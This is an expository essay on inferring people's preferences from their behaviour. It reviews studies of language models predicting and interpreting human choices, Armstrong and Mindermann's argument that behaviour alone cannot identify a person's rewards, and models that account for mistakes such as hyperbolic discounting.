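Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested language models on inferring choices from preferences and preferences from choices. For the first test, they used a large collection of people's choices between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had each answered each problem five times. The researchers gave the models the payoffs and probabilities for 9,831 of these problems and asked which gamble a person would choose.

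The benchmark for a rational choice was the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated with this benchmark at 0.94. People's actual choices correlated with the benchmark at 0.48 and with GPT-4o's predictions at 0.61.

Part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 arises because GPT-4o gave one answer per problem, while the human figure uses the proportion of answers that favoured each gamble. If people were Boltzmann-rational with a low β, and the differences in expected value were normally distributed, their choices would correlate with the benchmark at about 0.80. The human figure of 0.48 is well below that, so random errors probably don't explain the whole gap. People also depart from expected value systematically. With gains, they tend to take risks when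 the chance of winning is small and play safe when it is larger, and with losses they tend to do the opposite.

Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions of people's choices were less rational but also less accurate. In some problems, GPT-4 Turbo's answers seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to what people had chosen.

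The second test reused Jern and colleagues' 47 choices about candies and electric shocks, which students had ranked by how strongly each suggested a preference for item X. In a small example that Jern and colleagues give of their model's calculation, each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to the person choosing, with a 40% chance of 2. If the person takes X when the only alternative is A, the chance that X is worth 2 rises to 51%. If B is also available, it rises to 56%.

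GPT-4 Turbo could not produce a valid ranking of all 47 choices at once. Liu and colleagues therefore had the language models compare the choices two at a time, in all 1,081 possible pairs, and ranked the choices by how many comparisons they won. The table shows the correlations between rankings, using whichever of Jern and colleagues' two main models fitted better:

| Rankings compared | Candies | Shocks |
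|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, and people | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, and the rational model | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o without it, and people | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| People, and the rational model | 0.98 | 0.93 |

GPT-4o interpreted choices much as people do, although it predicted people's choices poorly. On the shock rankings, it was closer to people than to the rational model, so it may share some of their shortcuts. Many of the students seem to have used shortcuts, because for 21 of the 39 whose shock rankings Jern and colleagues analysed, a single feature of the cards, such as how many options the person gave up, predicted the ranking at least as well as the full model.

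Liu and colleagues conclude that language models share people's tendency to see others as more rational than they are. That fits the results, but readers don't expect others to be perfectly rational. In another experiment, Jern and colleagues asked 30 people to compare someone who chose candy X once with someone who made the same choice several times. A perfectly rational person would always choose the same way, so the repetitions would add no information. Participants still took the repeated choices as stronger evidence that the person liked X, which makes sense if people sometimes choose badly.

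Liu and colleagues also did not ask people to predict other people's gambles. They cite earlier work finding that people expect others to share their own attitude to risk, but less strongly. GPT-4o may therefore predict more rational choices than readers would. If so, its estimates of readers' inferences would also be wrong for stories about risk. The 47 choices can't be used to test this because they involve no risk. The people making them are also hypothetical, so GPT-4o's correlation of 0.97 with readers is not evidence that either could identify a real person's preferences.

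These experiments used models from early 2024. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 newer ones, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on a different task. The models chose between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a jar of jam, after a sentence that presented the purchase as a treat or a routine necessity. The researchers were testing a theory that people pay more attention to quality and less to price when they see a purchase as a treat.

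All 12 models chose the premium product more often when the purchase was a treat, on average more than twice as often. But in the ten models whose attention Sun and colleagues could measure, they found both of the predicted changes in attention in only 26% of the combinations of model and type of cue. Neither larger size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably made the models less sensitive to context, so more capable models don't necessarily choose more rationally.

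Sun and colleagues compared the models with a theory and earlier research, but did not give people the same task. Still, the results suggest how a language model could supply a plausible action likelihood for the wrong reason. It might correctly expect a woman to buy the expensive jam as a treat, but misjudge how a higher price would have changed her decision. An inference about how much she values quality depends on how she weighs it against price.

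### When the options themselves are vague

An observer who knows the payoffs and probabilities can at least calculate which gamble was better. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, studied choices between lotteries described without exact numbers. Their dataset, TextualChoices-1K, contains 1,000 pairs of lotteries that a language model described in words. About 31 people chose between the lotteries in each pair, and their bonuses depended on the real payoffs. Some descriptions deliberately emphasized a lottery's advantages or disadvantages, although the model had instructions not to lie directly.

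In one pair, the first lottery pays 1 for certain, and the second pays 5 with 23% probability and 2 otherwise. Anyone who saw the numbers should choose the second, since even its worse outcome pays more than the first. In the written descriptions, the first is consistent but "cannot offer any surprisingly high rewards", while the second is for "risk-takers who seek the excitement of a larger possible gain". A cautious reader who saw only these descriptions could sensibly choose the first. Marantz and Plonsky point out that almost any choice may count as rational when the options are described this vaguely.

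An observer who knew the payoffs but hadn't read the descriptions would take that choice for a mistake, while one who had read them would see it as caution. To infer what someone wanted, a model therefore has to account for what the person was told about the options and how they understood it.

Marantz and Plonsky compared several ways of predicting what proportion of people would choose each lottery. They trained or adjusted each method on up to 900 pairs and tested it on the other 100. The typical error here is the square root of the mean squared error they report:

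| Method | Typical error, in percentage points | Predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with extra training on people's choices, described in words and in numbers | 10 | 88% |
| A statistical model using numerical summaries of the texts | 12 | 89% |
| A language model acting as a participant | 13 | 87% |
| A statistical model using features from a theory of choice | 20 | 73% |

With only about 31 people per pair, chance can produce an error of up to 9 points, so the trained GPT-4o had little room to improve. The last row is based on BEAST, a theory that people choose by imagining possible outcomes in a partly biased way. For each pair, a language model judged such things as which lottery had the better worst case, and the statistical model used those judgments. A model based on BEAST slightly outperformed GPT-4o on gambles with exact numbers, so the problem may lie in the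 language model's judgments rather than in the theory. Marantz and Plonsky acknowledge that they may not have captured key parts of BEAST.

In this test, the trained GPT-4o predicted choices more accurately than a theory of choice did, but it is harder to use for inverse planning. It predicts what a group will choose without representing what any member wants, so it provides no preferences to compare using Bayes' rule. The theory has separate terms for such things as caution and pessimism, which an observer could try to infer.

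### Four explanations for a missed train

Even a clear account of an odd action can leave its cause open. Suppose a story reads: "Maya had a ticket for the nine o'clock train. At ten to nine she was in the station café, and she ordered another coffee. The train left without her." At least four explanations fit:

- **A weak preference.** She doesn't much mind whether she catches the train.
- **A false belief.** She thinks it leaves at half past nine.
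- **An unmentioned obstacle.** She uses a wheelchair, and the lift to the platform is broken.
- **A mistake.** She knows the time of the train but loses track of the time in the café.

Only the first is about what she wants. Suppose that before reading about the coffee, an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that she barely wants to catch the train and an 80% chance that she wants to very much. If nothing else is going on, she stays in the café with a probability of 0.5 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. If one of the other three explanations is true, she stays whatever she wants. The conclusion then depends on how likely the observer considers each of those three to be beforehand, assuming for simplicity that at most one of them is true:

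| Prior probability of each of the other three explanations | Posterior probability that she barely wanted to catch the train |
|---|---|
| 0% | 93% |
| 1% | 76% |
| 5% | 48% |
| 15% | 28% |

A model that considers only preferences corresponds to the first row and assigns a probability close to 1 to Maya not caring. The story doesn't determine which row is right. Further details, such as Maya running for the platform at five past nine, could help, but only because observers already have ideas about how people behave after making a mistake.

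### Why watching for longer does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem remains even for an observer with unlimited evidence. They describe a person by two things: a reward function R, which assigns a value to every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. Their planner is broader than a route-finding algorithm, since it includes all the person's biases and limitations. Together the two produce a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation:

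p(R) = π

The observer knows π perfectly and wants to find R. But for any reward function there is some planner that produces exactly the same behaviour, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function at all. Alice's walk to the bronze trophy, for instance, fits all of these combinations:

| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To reach the bronze trophy | She takes the best route |
| To avoid the bronze trophy | She always does the opposite of what would help |
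| Nothing in particular | She follows this route whatever its value |
| To take exactly these steps, for their own sake | She does whatever is most rewarding at each moment |

The second row has a direct counterpart in the Boltzmann-rational choice rule. In this rule, β and the values of the actions appear only as a product, so reversing the signs of β and every value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A milder version of the problem remains when β stays positive, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every value. Someone who chooses carefully but has weak preferences can therefore behave exactly like someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly.

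Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to identify the correct row of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program contains enough information to produce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The last two rows add very little to that description, so they are among the simplest explanations available. The second row is about as simple as the first, because it only adds two reversals.

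They also argue that a realistic account of a person would be much more complex, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias. For example, an irrelevant number can influence how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. All the comparisons of simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, though the result about reversed preferences needs only a language that can express a reversal briefly.

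An assistant that acted on the wrong reward function could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without assumptions about the planner, anything an assistant does will have at least half the largest possible regret under some possible reward function.

People do manage to judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, which observation alone can't supply, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. Inverse planning already includes one, that β is positive. This rules out an Alice who always works against her own goals, but it isn't enough to decide among the explanations for Maya's coffee.

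### Modelling particular kinds of mistake

One remedy is to model the mistakes people make. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extend models of agents that plan only part of the way and represent three kinds of mistake in a probabilistic program. An agent can confuse its goal with a similar one, follow a poor plan because its planning resources are limited, or carry out an action it didn't intend. Alanqary and colleagues argue that people allow for such mistakes when they decide whether to teach, help, blame or forgive someone. Including these mistakes in a model could therefore bring its inferences closer to both readers' judgments and the truth.

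Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman consider false beliefs, poor planning and hyperbolic discounting. People who discount hyperbolically give too much weight to rewards that are close in time. Suppose that Lena assigns a value of 6 to being rested at 7 a.m. and a value of 3 to watching another episode of a series at 11 p.m., and divides each value by 1 plus the hours she has to wait. At noon, the episode is worth 3/12, or 0.25, and being rested is worth 6/20, or 0.30, so she plans to go to bed. At 11 p.m., the episode is worth 3 and being rested only 6/9, or 0.67, so she watches it.

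In an ordinary Boltzmann-rational model, each late night is a separate choice that might have been a random error. If the only hypotheses are that Lena prefers the episode by 1 unit or prefers rest by 1 unit, then at β = 1 each late night favours the episode by 2.7 to 1, and five nights favour it by 148 to 1. Because her bias acts in the same direction every night, more evidence raises the probability the model assigns to the wrong preference.

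A modeller who includes hyperbolic discounting can infer Lena's bias and her preferences together. But the modeller has to think of the bias first, and any bias left out of the model will still look like a preference. At the same time, the more mistakes a model allows, the less any action reveals about what someone wants, as in the lower rows of Maya's table. Someone also has to decide whether Lena's preference at noon or at 11 p.m. is what she really wants. Calling the late nights a mistake is a normative assumption, even if most people would agree with it.

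### Reasons given in the text

A written account can also give the reason for an action. The sentence "She had misread the timetable" explains that Maya missed the train because of a false belief, so missing it is no longer evidence that she didn't care. A system such as LIRAS, which can represent false beliefs, could in principle use this sentence directly.

The weight a reason deserves depends on who gives it, as with verbs that name a goal. When explaining herself to the friend who was expecting her, Maya might blame the timetable whether or not she had misread it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, an explanation is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires an assumption about when people tell the truth.

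Honest explanations can be unreliable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed the values people reported. In another study, people sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after reading an argument for one side. A person's account is still useful evidence, especially about beliefs and obstacles that nobody else could see, but a model should include a probability that it is wrong.

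### Taking the assumptions from a language model

Another proposal is to get the normative assumptions from language models. These have learned from a lot of text in which people explain, excuse and criticise what others do, so they should have absorbed many of the assumptions that people share. For example, a chess champion who makes a weak move in a match for a large prize has probably made a mistake, but if he makes the same move against his young daughter, he may be letting her win. A language model can draw this distinction without anyone writing a rule for it.

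This would help most with the first question, what readers will conclude. The objection is that language models learn how people describe behaviour, which may differ from how people behave and what they want. Explanations like "she did this because she wanted that" are often incomplete, and many are an onlooker's guesses. Liu and colleagues also suggest that editing removes mistakes and bad reasoning from much of the models' training text, which could make people seem more rational than they are.

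The shared assumptions also vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. A language model trained mostly on American text might attribute Maya's late coffee to her character where an Indian reader would attribute it to her situation, or the other way round, and neither tendency shows which explanation is true.

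One can ask the language model to predict behaviour from goals and then apply Bayes' rule, as AutoToM does. This avoids relying directly on other people's explanations, but it works only if the predictions are good, and on the gambles they were not. Extra training on people's real choices can improve the predictions, as it did for Marantz and Plonsky. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even an observer who can predict everything a person will do can't tell what the person wants without further assumptions.
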